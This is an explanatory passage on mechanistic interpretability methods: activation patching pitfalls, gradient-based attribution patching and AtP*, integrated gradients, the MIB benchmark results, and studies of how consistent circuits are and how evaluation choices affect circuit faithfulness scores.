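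To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the two averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A. This output comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the experiment only seems to have found how the network represents the difference between the classes. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, the network no longer output A.

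That nearest point is the average of the two natural A activations, but it doesn't produce A here. This is another reason to be careful with averages as replacement values.

Some side effects of a patch appear only in contexts other than the one tested. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others, including some where C would not naturally occur. No experiment can test every context, so a patch that seems to have no side effects may still have them in contexts that weren't tested.

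As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the patch. Suppose the patch should give an activation the values "singular" and "past tense". They average natural activations that have both values, call the result c, and penalise the patched activation p for differing from it:

penalty = ½‖p − c‖² − ½ cos(p, c)

The first term measures the distance between the two vectors, and the second rewards them for pointing the same way. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial classification task, a variant of the penalty reduced the average distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting patches also transferred better to classes that were absent from training.

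The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to harmless and harmful shifts alike, and the group has tested the variant only on artificial data.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Even when an intervention is sound, repeating it for every component may take too much computation. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*, and patching each one would take a separate run. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022.

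Let F(n) be the measured output, such as the logit difference, when a component has the activation n, and let n′ be the replacement value. The true effect of the patch is F(n′) − F(n). If F were a straight line, its slope at n would be enough to calculate F(n′). Treating it as one gives

F(n′) ≈ F(n) + (n′ − n) · ∇F(n)

and therefore

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∇F(n)

The gradient, ∇F(n), describes how the output responds to a tiny change in each number in the activation. One backward pass, the operation used to calculate gradients during training, gives the gradient for every component. Estimating all 2.7 billion effects for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

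Attribution patching's estimate can be badly wrong when the output isn't linear in the activation. Suppose the output F(x) equals the activation x up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. If the clean activation is 3 and the replacement is 0, the patch lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so multiplying the change in activation by the slope gives an estimated effect of −3 × 0 = 0, even though the output depends entirely on this component.

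An attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token responds very little to small changes, so gradients can greatly underestimate the effect of a large patch. When only one token's key changes, the weight w on that token is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the other tokens. If a patch lowers s from 10 to −2, the weight falls from nearly 1 to 0.12. The slope at s = 10 is 0.000045, so the gradient estimate of the fall is about 0.0005, while the actual fall is 0.88.

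Kramár and colleagues correct this in an improved method called AtP\*. For queries and keys, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only to estimate the effect of those weights on the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On one pair of prompts in Pythia 12B, the correction accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention components that the original method had missed.

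AtP\* also addresses effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient method overestimates the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. When they block the layer that carries the opposing effect, the direct effect is no longer cancelled. The procedure needs an extra backward pass for every layer, which takes noticeably more compute, but still far less than patching every component.

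Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. Actually patching those components then shows which ones the estimate wrongly ranked high. Components wrongly ranked low are more of a problem, because researchers may never test them. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, to estimate the probability that they have missed an important one.

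Integrated gradients take a different approach. They average the slope at several points between the original value and the replacement:

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · average of ∇F at Z points between n and n′

In the earlier example, five evenly spaced points between 3 and 0 could be 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The slopes at these points are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. The true effect is −1, and more points would bring the estimate closer to it.

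*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of applying this to the connections in a model. The first moves gradually between the two prompts' input vectors, and the number of runs grows with Z. The second moves gradually between the activations at each layer, so the number of runs also grows with the number of layers. With Z = 5, a 12-layer model needs on the order of 5 runs for the first method and 60 for the second. Both belong to the EAP-IG family, which several of the circuit studies described earlier used.

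### Tests with planted circuits

These methods are all hard to check on an ordinary language model because nobody knows the true circuit. One solution is to test them on a model with a known circuit, such as a transformer that Tracr has compiled from a program. However, the components of compiled models interact much more weakly than those of trained models.

InterpBench (2024) offers an alternative, which is to train a model to use a circuit chosen in advance. Mueller and colleagues followed its approach to plant a circuit for indirect object identification. They then scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

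The best method, EAP-IG with activations, scored 0.81. Patching every connection exactly scored only 0.28, worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the exact method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples for it. The exact method also tests each connection separately, so even if it measures each effect accurately, it can misjudge connections that matter only in combination.

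### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The planted circuit is one part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025 to compare methods on the same tasks. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Besides the model with the planted circuit, it uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though not every model is tested on every task. Researchers can submit new methods to public leaderboards, which score them on hidden test data.

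One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. At each size, Mueller and colleagues replace every activation outside the circuit with its value from another prompt and calculate the circuit's faithfulness, f. This is the recovery score used in patching, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

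Two scores combine the results for different circuit sizes. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. If f were 1.2 at every size, the first score would be an excellent 1.2, but the second would be 0.2 instead of the ideal 0, because the circuit would have left out components that hurt the model's performance.

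The table gives this second score for several methods, along with their results on the planted circuit. The UGS method learns which connections to keep.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | ARC Easy, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run |
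| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG with inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG with activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but no method was best in every case. On GPT-2 small, the most studied model, five methods were almost tied, and they differed clearly only on other models and tasks. Methods that select whole components did poorly, partly because including a component also includes all its outgoing connections.

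A method can score well even if its very small circuits don't work, because the score is an area measured over the share of connections kept. Circuits with at most 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of that range, while those with 50% to 100% account for half.

A later study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this matters in practice. It compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. On a copying task in Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits that ACDC found contained about 3% to 12% of the connections and kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. The task and measure differ from MIB's, so the results don't contradict the benchmark, but its leading method isn't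 the best choice for every purpose.

MIB's other track tests how well methods locate a particular variable inside an activation. When adding two numbers, for example, a model might represent whether to carry a 1. To test a proposed location, Mueller and colleagues copy the activation there from "30 + 47", which needs no carry, into "17 + 25", which does. If the location holds the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these swaps that give the expected answer.

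DAS generally did best. For the position of the right answer in ARC questions, it averaged 74% across layers in Llama 3.1, compared with 47% for copying the whole vector. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation.

For the carry, however, no method scored above 46% in Gemma 2, even at its best layer. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the model may not use one, and this track has no planted answer to show which is true. A high score is also open to doubt, because DAS trains its patches to produce the expected output and the test scores them on that same output. Most of these tests are on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider dormant pathways less of a risk than inside an MLP block.

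### Whether repeated searches find the same circuit

Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task, which assumes that another search would find much the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with the copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They kept this rule fixed but varied the words across five conditions, drawing them from four groups that ranged from rarer to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

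Most of the variation between the circuits found for rare and common words came from repeating the search, not from the kind of word. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits for different groups of words shared on average 36.6% of the connections found in either, while two circuits for the same group, found with different prompts, shared 38.5%.

The circuits differed much less in what they did. A circuit found with one set of prompts had 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy on another set from the same group. Connections that appeared only in one group's circuits also helped on the other groups. Adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group.

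Swapping activations gave the same result. In the four larger models, copying the final token's residual stream from one prompt into a second made the model output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used words from the same group.

However, the circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, those found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while those found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, circuits transferred well between groups of words, and neither the size difference nor the accuracy gap appeared consistently.

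These results would mean little if the tests couldn't detect a real difference between mechanisms. To check that they could, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised during training, depending on the prompt's first token. Removing attention heads damaged copying and removing MLP blocks damaged recall, which confirmed that six of the models used separate mechanisms. In all six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

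The finding is therefore good evidence that two different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. It applies to connections between components, combined across token positions. The researchers didn't test for specialisation at individual positions or in features within a component. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. In the four larger models, the connections found in all five conditions fell short of a complete circuit, but those found in at least three recovered at least 99% of the difference.

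### How the test affects a circuit's score

The way researchers test a circuit can change its score more than the choice of prompts does. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for the core shared by all conditions in Pythia 1.4B, and by 22 points in the smallest model. A circuit can therefore seem to explain a behaviour mainly because the test includes connections that the circuit leaves out.

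A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on the replacement value. In the three largest models, complete circuits kept at least 79% of the model's accuracy when values from corrupted prompts replaced all activations outside them. Accuracy fell almost to chance when zeros replaced the same activations.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders already warned about this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that scores are sensitive to the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Mueller and colleagues cite it for the related point that the choice of the second prompt largely defines the task.

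A circuit's score doesn't always drop sharply when it is tested with a different intervention. Kadu and colleagues predicted in advance that circuits found with either of two interventions would score at least 0.85 under that intervention and at least 0.25 lower under the other. The results did not meet this criterion, and the two searches selected largely the same components. The researchers point out that this overlap doesn't prove that scores will carry over in other cases, so circuits still need to be tested with more than one intervention.
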